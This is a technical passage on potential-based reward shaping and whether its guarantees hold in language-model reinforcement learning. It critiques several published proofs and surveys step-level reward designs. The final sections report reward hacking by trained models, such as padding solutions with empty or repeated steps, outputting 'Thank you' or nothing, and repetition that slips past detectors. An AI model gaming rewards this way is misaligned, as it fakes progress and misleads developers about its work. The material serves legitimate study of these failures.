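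Wiewiora compared two learners. The first starts from some table and receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but its table starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$. For the same move, the first learner's error is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

and the second learner's is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\bigl[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\bigr] - \bigl[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\bigr].$$

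These are equal, so both tables change by the same amount and still differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. In the A–B example, if the first table starts with all zeros, a first move from A to B gives both learners an error of 0.9. The first learner's error comes from the shaping reward, and the second's comes from its initial estimate for B.

Both learners also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates within a state. This is true of always taking the action with the highest estimate, of doing so with occasional random moves, and of softmax sampling, which favours actions with higher estimates. Wiewiora concluded that when the estimates are stored in a table, designers can set the initial values instead of changing the rewards. The result also extends to related algorithms, as Wiewiora showed, but Bahrpeyma warns against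 assuming it for every learning rule or for neural networks.

### Potentials that change during training

Many designers compute potentials from something that changes as training goes on, such as the learner's own value estimates. Some researchers had believed that the potential must settle before the agent can. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise for shaping rewards of the form

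$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t),$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent arrived at $s$ and $s'$. The amount credited on arrival at a state is then the amount deducted on departure, apart from the discount, so the sum telescopes as before. They illustrated the result with random potentials that never settled.

The program has to follow this rule exactly. Suppose the agent arrives at B when its potential is 1, and the potential then falls to 0.5. The program should still deduct 1 when the agent leaves. If it deducts only 0.5, the trip from A to B and back earns 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the agent can gain reward this way each time the potential falls while it is at B.

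This can happen by accident in algorithms that store past moves and learn from them again. Bahrpeyma points out that the cancellation fails if a program updates the arrival potential of a stored move but keeps the old departure potential. Recomputing both with the current potential restores the proper form, although the learner then faces a series of differently shaped tasks. Bahrpeyma also cautions that when the potential depends on the learner's internal state, a guarantee may hold only for a larger process that includes the learner, not for the original task.

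If the potential changes during training, shaping is no longer equivalent to adding the potential to the learner's initial values, because the initial table can't contain later changes. Devlin and Kudenko showed that a learner with shaping and one with adjusted initial values can then come to explore differently. Under the standard conditions for convergence, a single agent still reaches an optimal policy with either method.

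### Potentials over the learning history

Curiosity rewards depend on what the agent has already seen as well as its current state. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends potentials to cover these rewards. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), the agent starts with beliefs about which environment it might be in, and its state includes the full history $h_t$ of states, actions and rewards so far. The shaping reward is $\gamma\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$. For example, $\phi$ could be the number of different states the agent has visited since training began.

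They also show that shaping of this form keeps the best learning algorithm best in meta-learning, where developers optimize the learning algorithm itself over many possible environments. The original argument applies because the history is part of the state. They tested this by training an agent to learn well on simple gambling problems with unknown odds.

Ordinary training needs more conditions. The learner seeks a policy that does well in each episode, but the history carries over from one episode to the next, so the potential doesn't return to zero when an episode ends. Lidayan and colleagues require a potential that is bounded and only rises. Such a potential can eventually rise so little that the gain doesn't outweigh a given loss of base reward. According to Bahrpeyma, the exact conclusion is that for any margin, however small, there is a point in training after which the shaped policy's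 base return is within that margin of the best. By contrast, a simple reward for unpredictable observations can keep an agent watching a television that changes channels at random for as long as the reward lasts.

### Rewards that depend on the action

Potentials can also depend on the action, but then $Q' = Q - \Phi(s,a)$, which subtracts different amounts from different actions. If two actions are worth 1 and 0.81, and their potentials are 0.5 and 0, their shaped values are 0.5 and 0.81, so the worse action has the higher value. As *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains, the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back when it chooses, which restores 1 and 0.81. A guarantee for such a method therefore depends on how the agent chooses actions as well as on the reward.

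Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) keeps the best policies without using a potential difference. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) require that every action that is best under the base reward stay best after shaping, and that every worse action stay strictly worse. Potential-based shaping meets both requirements by adding the same total to every action's return. ADOPS lets the added total vary between actions and corrects it only where it would break a requirement.

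Suppose again that two actions have base values of 1 and 0.81, and that an exploration bonus adds nothing to the first action's return and 0.1 to the second's. The totals are 1 and 0.91, so ADOPS doesn't change the bonus. If the bonus instead adds 0.3 to the second action's return, that action has the higher total, 1.11, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.19. If several actions are equally good under the base reward, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep them tied.

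This is consistent with the necessity half of the theorem, which applies to a fixed $F$ that must be safe for any environment and base reward. ADOPS computes its correction from the base values of the current task, so the correction changes with the task. The ideal version needs the true values, which the learner doesn't have, so the practical version uses the learner's estimates. A large enough error in those estimates could let a harmful bonus through. Bahrpeyma adds that the formal guarantee assumes training settles only on stable policies.

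Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are so rare that agents need a curiosity bonus to find them. They compared it with three earlier methods that preserve the best policies. One subtracts all the accumulated bonuses at the last step of the episode, another subtracts them after a delay, and the third fades the bonus out before training ends. ADOPS did better than the uncorrected bonus, but none of the three earlier methods did. A version adapted to step scores applies the same idea to reasoning in language models.

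### Speed, unfinished training and the base reward

The failures in Montezuma's Revenge are consistent with the theorem, which concerns which policies are best, not how soon an agent finds them. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which takes its potentials from a language model's judgements, warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by steering exploration away from productive states. Wiewiora's equivalence helps explain why. When an agent has to find a goal, initial estimates that are too low can make the search take time exponential in the number of states and actions, whereas estimates that are too high keep the time polynomial if moves have predictable results.

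Adding the same constant to every potential does not change the best policies in theory, but Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that it can make shaping noticeably more effective for neural networks. For a learner that stores its value estimates in a table, adding the constant is equivalent to starting with more optimistic or more pessimistic estimates. Researchers have proved that particular forms of shaping speed up learning, but those proofs need more assumptions than that the shaping is potential-based.

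The theorem also doesn't guarantee how good a policy will be when training stops early. Suppose the agent in the A–B example can also stay at A, and the developers mistakenly set $\Phi(A) = 1$ and $\Phi(B) = 0$. Staying now gives a reward of −0.1 per step, and moving to B gives −1. Going to the goal is still best, with a return of −1 + 0.9 × (1 + 0) = −0.1, compared with −1 for staying forever. But an agent that hasn't yet found the goal has seen only that the penalty for moving to B is ten times the penalty for staying one step. If the developers stop training at that point, the agent may never leave A.

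Even when training is complete and the potential is well chosen, shaping does not correct flaws in the base reward, such as the game score that rewarded circling in the boat race.

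## Whether the proof holds in language-model training

Potential-based shaping keeps its guarantee in language-model training if the finished response has a potential of zero. Two recent proofs of invariance for language-model rewards omit this condition, and the rewards they cover change which policies are best. But when the condition is met and training gives each whole response a single score, as GRPO usually does, the shaping has no effect.

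### Text generation as a decision process

In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) model text generation in the usual way, with the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, a base reward on the last step and no discounting. When the model outputs its end marker, the process enters an end state that gives no further reward.

Language-model training meets most of the conditions in Ng and colleagues' theorem. A finite vocabulary and a length limit make the number of states finite, though very large, and the length limit also ensures that every policy reaches an end state. The designer only has to set the potential of the end state to zero.

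Text generation also differs from the bicycle and A–B examples because the text only grows, so no state recurs. Each state contains its whole history, so any score of unfinished text, such as a judge's estimate of progress or a forecast of the remaining length, can serve as a potential. The score can use a reference answer, which is fixed for each prompt, but not anything the text so far leaves open, such as whether the final answer will be correct.

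An agent's text also includes the results of its tool calls, so the next state can be random, but the shaping rewards still cancel along every path. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the result for potentials that depend on the full history, provided the shaping uses the same discount as the return and the final potential is zero.

### One score for the whole response

With no discount, the shaping rewards for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ add up to $\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)$. If $\Phi(y)$ is zero for every finished response, the total is $-\Phi(x)$, whatever the model writes. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which covers training a controller for the software around a fixed language model, has a theorem of this form under the same two conditions.

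In GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes this total. Suppose four responses have base rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the prompt has a potential of 0.3. Shaping changes the rewards to 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3 and lowers their mean from 0.25 to −0.05. The differences from the mean are still 0.75 and −0.25, so the advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58. The shaping therefore has no effect here. It can affect learning only if training gives different parts of a response different credit.

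The same reasoning gives developers a simple test for an added term, which is to sum it over a few finished responses to the same prompt. If any two totals differ, the term changes the best response for some base reward, so it has no general guarantee, even if it is documented as potential-based. If the total is the same for every possible response to the prompt, the term is potential-based, and the potential of any unfinished text is minus the shaping reward still to come.

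### Credit for each token

Some training methods credit each token with the rewards that come after it. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that shaping changes the sum of rewards from state $s_t$ onwards by $-\Phi(s_t)$. This amount depends on the text so far but not on the token the model chooses next, so it acts as a baseline.

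A baseline doesn't change the average update. The update multiplies the credit for a token by $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$, the direction that makes the token more probable. Averaged over the tokens the model might choose, the baseline contributes

$$-\Phi(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = -\Phi(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = -\Phi(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so pushes that raise some of them are balanced by pushes that lower others.

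Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with equal probability, and the first leads to a reward of 1 and the second to 0. If a single parameter controls the odds, $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.5 for the first token and −0.5 for the second.

| Potential before the choice | Update after first token | Update after second token | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | −0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.25 |
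| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | −0.5 × 2 = −1 | 0.25 |

A potential of 0.5 removes all the noise from the update, and a potential of −2 adds a lot. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against mistaking a baseline for a penalty or an extra reward, because it changes only the variance of the estimate. A potential works the same way only if each token's credit includes all the later shaping rewards. If a program credits a token only with the reward for its own step, no later reward cancels the gain from raising the potential.

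Han and Hu describe a further complication, which arises because developers often generate responses with one program and train with another. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the generating program may also be running an older copy of the model. To correct for these differences, the training program weights each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities, and it often caps the ratio so that a few samples don't dominate. With a cap, a baseline's effect on the update no longer averages to zero.

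Suppose the generating program gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios are then 1.6 and 0.4, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.2 and −0.8. Adding 1 to both rewards changes the average update by 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0. Capping the ratio at 1.2 makes the change 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04.

GRPO with one score per response is still unaffected by $-\Phi(x)$, because subtracting the group mean removes any constant shift. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove $-\Phi(s_t)$, which varies from point to point. Han and Hu analyse score centering, a correction that subtracts from each weighted gradient its average over all possible next tokens. This would also remove the effect of $-\Phi(s_t)$, because $-\Phi(s_t)$ is fixed before the model chooses the token.

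### When the finished response keeps its potential

Suppose the developers use a fluency score as the potential, with a weight of 2, and give the finished response its ordinary score instead of zero. The prompt has a potential of zero.

| Response | Base reward | Fluency score | Total if the score is kept | Total with zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but terse | 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1 |
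| Wrong but fluent | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |

The wrong answer now earns more because the shaping has become an ordinary bonus on the finished response. As with the earlier tone bonus, which had the same scores, this happens at any weight above about 1.43.

Designers can write any bonus on a finished response in potential-based form by giving all unfinished text a potential of zero and the finished response a potential equal to the bonus. So if they can choose the final potential freely, the label "potential-based" is no evidence that a response-level bonus is safe.

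The mistake is easy to make, because a scorer is likely to be most reliable on complete text, and a final potential of zero lowers the fluent answer's reward by 1.8 on its last token. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) define the final potential as zero. They derive their potential from a model's comparisons of images of simulated robots. They also keep it below 0.9 when the reward for reaching the goal is 1, so that the last step to success still has a positive reward.

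The proof in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* relies on an infinite horizon, over which the discount shrinks the final potential to zero. The discount doesn't do this in episodes that end. The paper's numerical check uses a three-state task with a discount of 0.9, in which the best policy reaches the end state in two moves and earns 0.9. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the paper reports a best return of 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, where 0.81 is the end state's potential discounted over two moves. With a final potential of zero, the return would have been −0.1.

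The best policy was still the same in the check, but the task has only one end state, so the check couldn't reveal a case where a worse ending scores higher than a better one. Even in this task, a potential of −2 at the end and zero elsewhere would break the guarantee, because finishing would earn 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72, less than the roughly −0.47 from moving back and forth forever.

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, deliberately keep a nonzero final potential so that failed responses get credit for partial progress. They break a reference solution into $n$ points, the last of which is the answer, and reward the model for each new point it reaches. They credit all $n$ points to any response that reaches the answer, to prevent a failed response from scoring higher than a correct one that used a different method.

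They prove that the best policies are then the same as under a reward for the answer alone, provided that some policy is certain to reach the answer. Suppose instead that $n$ is 10 and a model has only two options. A risky method succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise reaches 2 points, for an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. A cautious method always reaches 8 points but never solves the problem, and the partial credit favours it. In theory, a policy that writes out the right answer exists for any single prompt, but a real network may have no policy that does so for a large set of hard problems.

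### The Thinking Reward Model proof

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a Thinking Reward Model to score the quality of a model's reasoning. They apply the score only when the answer is correct:

$$r = r_v\,\bigl(1 - \alpha + \alpha\,\sigma(r_t)\bigr).$$

Here $r_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $r_t$ is the thinking score, and $\sigma$ maps $r_t$ to the range from 0 to 1. With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.2$, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1. The paper's theorem is that training on $r$ preserves the set of policies that are best under $r_v$.

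In their proof, Zhang and colleagues define the potential of unfinished text as its thinking score if the answer is correct, and as zero otherwise. The shaping rewards then add up to the thinking score of the finished response, multiplied by a discount factor. They use that score as the bonus and apply the standard argument for potential-based shaping. But that argument requires a final potential of zero, and here it is the entire bonus. Their potential also depends on whether the eventual answer is correct, which can't be determined from the unfinished text.

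A simple case contradicts the theorem. If two correct responses have squeezed thinking scores of 0.9 and 0.5, their rewards are 0.98 and 0.90 under $r$, but both are 1 under $r_v$. A policy that always writes the second response is therefore optimal under $r_v$ but not under $r$.

A weaker claim does hold. If every prompt has a correct answer and the model can produce any response, then any policy that is best under $r$ always answers correctly, so it is also best under $r_v$. This is probably the most useful reading of the theorem, because it means good-looking reasoning can't make a wrong answer outscore a right one. It also fits the method's purpose of favouring some correct responses over others, which a reward that preserved the whole set of best policies couldn't do.

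The weaker claim covers only policies that are free to be right every time. A real model may have to choose between styles of reasoning that differ in accuracy. If one style is always correct and earns 0.90 each time, and another is correct 95% of the time and earns 0.98 when correct, the second has the higher average reward, about 0.93.

In the experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 46.0% on five mathematics benchmarks after training with the thinking reward, compared with 44.0% after training on correctness alone. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the averages were 24.2% and 20.4%. These results support the method whether or not the theorem is true.

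### The MeRLa proof

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) describes a method called MeRLa. A small network scores each response, and the training program adds 0.3 times this score to the base reward. The network learns to score responses before the main training begins, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses from 64 auxiliary tasks.

Chu writes the score as a sum of potential differences over the tokens. In the proof sketch, Chu states that the total depends only on the initial and terminal states, and concludes that it "does not depend on the policy". This would be true if every episode ended at the same potential, as in a task with a single goal. In text generation, the terminal state is the finished response, which depends on the policy.

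MeRLa includes a "conservation loss", which penalises the network when its scores depart from the potential-based form. Chu reports a final loss of 0.0034 and acknowledges that the guarantee is exact only when the loss is zero. But even a loss of zero would not establish invariance, because the form places no condition on the final potential and any score of a finished response therefore fits it.

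The reported gains also suggest that the added term changes the objective. An invariant term would add the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt, and GRPO would remove it. Chu reports that MeRLa raised GRPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, from 84.3% to 90.8%. If the added term caused this improvement, it added more reward to some responses than to others.

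MeRLa's network is better understood as a second learned reward model. It may well correct weaknesses in the first, but developers would need to test it like any other learned reward. Even a valid proof that the shaping preserves the best policy wouldn't support Chu's conclusion that it can't reduce expected performance, because training may stop before reaching that policy.

### Value estimates that lag behind the shaping

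PPO's second network, called the critic, supplies the baseline. PPO builds its advantages from the errors

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate of the return still to come. Generalized advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced, adds up the current and later errors with weights $1, \gamma\lambda, (\gamma\lambda)^2$ and so on. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later errors get.

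In an appendix to a paper on recovering the prompts behind generated images, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PROMPTMINER*, prove that shaping leaves these errors unchanged if the critic's estimates also shift by $-\Phi$. The shaped error is

$$r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \gamma\bigl[V(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+1})\bigr] - \bigl[V(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \delta_t.$$

For every sampled response, the advantages are then the same with or without shaping, not just on average, and so are the updates. As in Wiewiora's result for Q-learning, shaping can speed up this kind of training only through something else, such as a critic that starts with better estimates.

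A program that adds the shaping reward but leaves the critic as it was gets different advantages until the critic catches up. With a final potential of zero, the difference is

$$-\Phi(s_t) + \gamma(1-\lambda)\bigl[\Phi(s_{t+1}) + \gamma\lambda\,\Phi(s_{t+2}) + \dots\bigr].$$

The first part is a harmless baseline. The second part rewards tokens that lead to text with a high potential. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.95, and one token leads to 20 further states with a potential of 0.9 each, while an alternative leads to 20 with a potential of 0.2 each. The first token's advantage is then higher by 0.7 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 0.45, even if both earn the same base reward.

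The guarantee about the best policies still holds, because it depends on the rewards, not the critic. But the updates favour high-potential text until the critic has learned how shaping shifts the values. At $\lambda = 1$, however, the average update is unbiased. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* advises developers to add the shaping before the training program reads the reward, so that the critic learns from the same rewards as the policy.

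If the potential also changes during training, the critic has to keep adjusting. *Length Value Model* (2026), which describes a model that predicts a response's remaining length, recommends keeping that model fixed when using it as a potential. Devlin and Kudenko's result allows the potential to change, as long as the program deducts the same amount it credited earlier. For language models, a simple way to do this is to score each response from start to finish with one version of the scorer. In GRPO, all responses in a group need the same version. If one version gives the prompt a potential of 0.3 and another gives it 0.5, otherwise equal responses will differ by 0.2 in reward.

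### Clipped scores

Whether clipping is safe depends on what the program clips. Clipping the potential, for example to between 0 and 1, preserves the guarantee because the clipped score is still a potential. The program must use the same clipped score for a state when the model arrives there and when it leaves. If a judge scores the state twice and gives different scores, the difference stays in the total reward.

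Clipping the changes in potential can break the guarantee. Suppose the potential goes from 0 to 0.5, down to 0.2, up to 0.6 and back to 0. The changes are 0.5, −0.3, 0.4 and −0.6, which add up to zero. If clipping removes the decreases, the total is 0.9, and the model can earn more reward by making mistakes and then correcting them. This can happen in text generation even though no state recurs, because the potential can still rise and fall repeatedly.

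Clipping the combined reward at each step can also favour a wrong answer. In the fluency example, suppose the weighted potential rises by small amounts at each step, the final potential is zero, and each step's reward is clipped to between −0.5 and 0.5. The fluent wrong answer gains 1.8 on the way and loses only 0.5 at the last step, for a total of 1.3. The correct answer gains 0.4 on the way, and clipping reduces its last reward from 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 to 0.5, for a total of 0.9.

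### Truncated responses

When a response hits the length limit, the guarantee still holds if the program treats the cut-off as an end state with a potential of zero, as Grześ requires. If the unfinished text keeps its potential, a model can earn reward by writing promising text and never finishing. At a weight of 2, an unfinished response with a potential of 0.9 would earn 1.8 in shaping reward, more than the base reward of 1 for a correct answer.

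PPO programs sometimes cut a long response into segments for training and use the critic's estimate in place of the rewards after the cut. The response hasn't ended there, so the potential at the cut should be kept. Li and colleagues show that the potentials then cancel if the critic's estimates have shifted accordingly. They also say that treating a truncated response as finished leaves the best policy unchanged, despite the extra term at the boundary. Grześ shows that this is true in general only if the potential at the cut is zero.

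### Mismatched discounts

The guarantee fails if the shaping and the return use different discounts. Suppose the return has no discount but the shaping reward is $0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. With a final potential of zero, the total for a response of $T$ tokens is

$$-\Phi(x) - 0.01\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

The sum penalizes every intermediate state. For a response of 1,000 tokens with an average potential of 0.5, the penalty is about 5, or five times the reward for a correct answer. The model then gets more reward by writing less, or by writing text with a low potential. Chu's formula has the same problem at any discount below 1, because it adds up the differences for all tokens without discounting the later ones.

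*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards that language models write. It doesn't claim invariance for these rewards because they don't enforce the discount correction.

Matching the discounts preserves the policies that are best for the discounted return, but developers may care about a different return. Schulman and colleagues aim to maximise the undiscounted total and use a discount only to reduce noise. They point out that the discount biases the updates even if the critic is accurate. Shaping with the same discount does not change this bias.

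### A KL penalty

The guarantee survives a KL penalty. If the model can represent any policy, the best one under a penalty with price $\beta$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Subtracting $\Phi(x)$ from the reward multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. If the model can represent only some policies, the shaping still changes the objective by the same amount for each of them, so their ranking stays the same.

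The penalty weakens the claim that holds for Zhang and colleagues' gated reward, because the best policy now gives wrong answers some probability. Suppose the reference model is right 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1. With the correctness reward alone, the best policy is wrong about 0.04% of the time. With the gated reward, it is wrong about 0.3% of the time if all the correct responses have thinking scores near the minimum. The two rewards no longer have the same best policy, although the difference here is small.

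A KL penalty doesn't restore invariance when the finished response keeps its potential. Chu describes the penalty as a second check against reward hacking, but sets $\beta$ to only 0.004. With that $\beta$ and a shaping weight of 0.3, a response whose learned score is 0.1 higher than another's has its odds relative to the other multiplied by $e^{7.5}$, or about 1,800.

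## Adding rewards for steps of reasoning

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, work well for choosing the best of several finished solutions but have been less successful as training rewards. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that outcome rewards can outperform step scores in reinforcement learning, and that step scores can lead to severe reward hacking.

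The effect of step rewards depends largely on how the training program combines the scores. If it adds up the 20 scores of a 20-step solution, it rewards the number of steps as well as their quality.

### Adding up the scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO and tested it on MATH, a collection of competition problems. A correct answer received a reward of 5, and a process reward model added up to 1 for each step. The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, some containing just one word or an emoji. One response received a total reward of 146.42, which requires more than 140 steps even if the answer was correct.

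That response was meant to find the tenth term of a sequence. It began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9 although they contained no working. Much later, a step that read only "nothing" scored 0.13. That score is low but positive, so 39 such steps together earn more than a correct answer.

How the developers labelled the scorer's training data may help explain this. They had a larger model continue each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Adding an empty step to a sound partial solution leaves the problem just as easy to finish, so the step would usually count as correct.

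The model solved 24.9% of the test problems before training and 30.6% after training on correctness alone. With step scores added, it solved 11.2% after the first pass through the training data. Normalizing the step scores delayed the drop, but accuracy still fell from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five. Adding a learned score for the whole solution made no difference, probably because training already included an exact check of the answer.

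Gao and colleagues confirmed the cause without further training by lengthening solutions and comparing their returns with those of the originals. They added empty steps such as "Step done" to the end, repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the last sentence. When step scores were summed, solutions with empty or repeated steps got far higher returns. Subtracting a fixed penalty per step or dividing the sum by the number of steps didn't solve the problem, because both methods could still favour a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough.

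### Capping the scores or taking differences

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs, called Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score $r_k$ and caps the result at zero:

$$r^{\text{clip}}_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\, 0).$$

A good step now earns nothing and a poor one is penalised, so the model can't gain by adding empty steps. But each extra step is another chance to be penalised, so the model can raise its reward by writing fewer. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the scorer gives 0.2 to each of ten steps in an unusual but correct derivation. The penalties total −6, and the correct answer adds 5, for a reward of −1. A wrong guess in a single step that scores 0.8 gets a higher reward, 0.

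Delta pays the difference between one step's score and the next. In a solution of $K$ steps, it ignores the last step's score, because the correctness reward already covers that step:

$$r^{\Delta}_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K. \end{cases}$$

If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the rewards are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0. They add up to 0.9 from the first step, 0.6 from the second and 0.8 from the third. In general, if the step scores have weight $\alpha$, the return from any step before the last is

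$$G_k = \alpha\, r_k + \text{correctness}.$$

This removes the incentive to pad, because the step scores can add at most $\alpha$ to the return, however long the solution is. But the return from step $k$ depends on the score of step $k$, which is the step the model is choosing. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, a correct answer adds 5 to the return, and the model can take either of two steps. The first scores 0.95 and leads to a correct answer half the time, for an average return of 0.95 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.45. The second scores 0.4 and leads to a correct answer 58% of the time, for an average return of 0.4 + 0.58 × 5 = 3.3. Delta favours the first step, even though it leads to a correct answer less often. Potential-based shaping can't do this, because it changes the return by an amount that is fixed before the model chooses.

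Delta resembles potential-based shaping but differs in timing. It deducts the score of step $k$ from the reward for step $k-1$, before the model has written step $k$. PPO credits a step only with the rewards from that step onwards, so step $k$ is credited with its own score but not charged the deduction. To fix this, the program could deduct $\alpha r_k$ at step $k$ and add it back at step $k+1$, ignoring the last step's score as before. The total reward from step $k$ onwards would then be $\alpha r_{k-1}$ plus correctness, and the score of step $k$ would cancel out. This is potential-based shaping with $-\alpha r_k$ as the potential after step $k$, and like any such shaping it would leave PPO's average update unchanged once the critic had adjusted.

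Both repairs prevented the collapse. Clip alone reached 30.3%, Delta alone 30.7%, and the two together 31.4%, compared with 30.6% when only correctness was rewarded. Gao and colleagues also tested the combination on five more models of up to 7 billion parameters. It changed accuracy on MATH, relative to rewarding only correctness, by between −0.4 and +0.7 percentage points when the models always chose the most probable token, and by +0.4 to +1.8 points when they sampled at random. The gains are fairly consistent but small, and Gao and colleagues report only one result for each condition.

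### Crediting the lowest score

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum of step scores with their minimum. Its method, PURE, scores a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets a return equal to the worst score, and every later step gets zero. The program approximates this by giving the lowest scores the largest weights and then summing the weighted scores as usual.

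A failed nine-step solution, in which the first three steps only think about the problem, illustrates the difference between summing step rewards and using their minimum. Summing gave the three thinking steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and every later step a negative credit, so the update made thinking more likely and solving less likely. The minimum-based method gave all nine steps negative credit, and the first incorrect step received the most negative credit.

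Researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems, using a scorer trained on human judgements of individual reasoning steps. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the sum of the step scores collapsed at about training step 25, with or without an added verifiable reward. By training step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Training with the minimum step score remained stable until about training step 270, when the step reward rose while correctness fell sharply. Until then, the step scores had helped the model learn faster, matching the accuracy of training on verifiable rewards alone in about 30% of the training steps.

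Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking:

- The model thinks about the problem but never solves it, which happened when they summed the scores.
- The model puts its whole response into one enormous step. This happened when they computed the baseline per step, which penalised responses with more steps.
- The model writes no solution at all, only "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer reads from left to right, so it gives such text a high score without knowing that nothing will follow.

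The last kind ended the runs that used the minimum without verifiable rewards. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a response with one harmless step is hard to outscore. Taking the minimum therefore encourages the model to write fewer steps, whereas summing encourages it to write more.

Cheng and colleagues then added a verifiable reward for a tenth of the problems, and training became about as stable as with verifiable rewards alone. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mixture averaged 53.3% on the five benchmarks, against 49.3% for step scores alone and 48.3% for verifiable rewards on every problem. Almost all of this gain came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The mixture scored 82.5% on it, and each alternative scored 60%. Without AMC23, the averages are 46.0%, 45.4% and 45.3%. The case for the mixture is stronger on the other two models, where it beats verifiable rewards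 alone by more than three points even without AMC23.

Training with the mixture still collapsed, at step 365, when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores on Qwen2.5-7B. Long, repetitive responses had begun to pass the answer check, and the model learned to produce them within five updates. Withholding the reward from correct but highly repetitive responses hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

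A later experiment suggests that verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems are not a dependable safeguard. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used PURE's code and settings with two scorers of their own, one trained on the same human judgements that Cheng and colleagues had used. With that scorer, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 steps, and adding the verifiable rewards didn't prevent this. On the other two models, training with both kinds of reward lasted longer, but at least one run still ended in reward hacking.

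Gadetsky and colleagues trained the other scorer without any labels, using a language model's own probabilities to judge where a solution first goes wrong. With this scorer, both Qwen2.5-Math models finished training without signs of hacking, even without verifiable rewards. Qwen2.5-7B, however, exploited it too. The researchers could not fully explain why the unlabelled scorer was harder to exploit. The difference had not shown up in an ordinary test of picking the best of eight solutions, where the two scorers were almost identical, at 60.0% and 60.1%.

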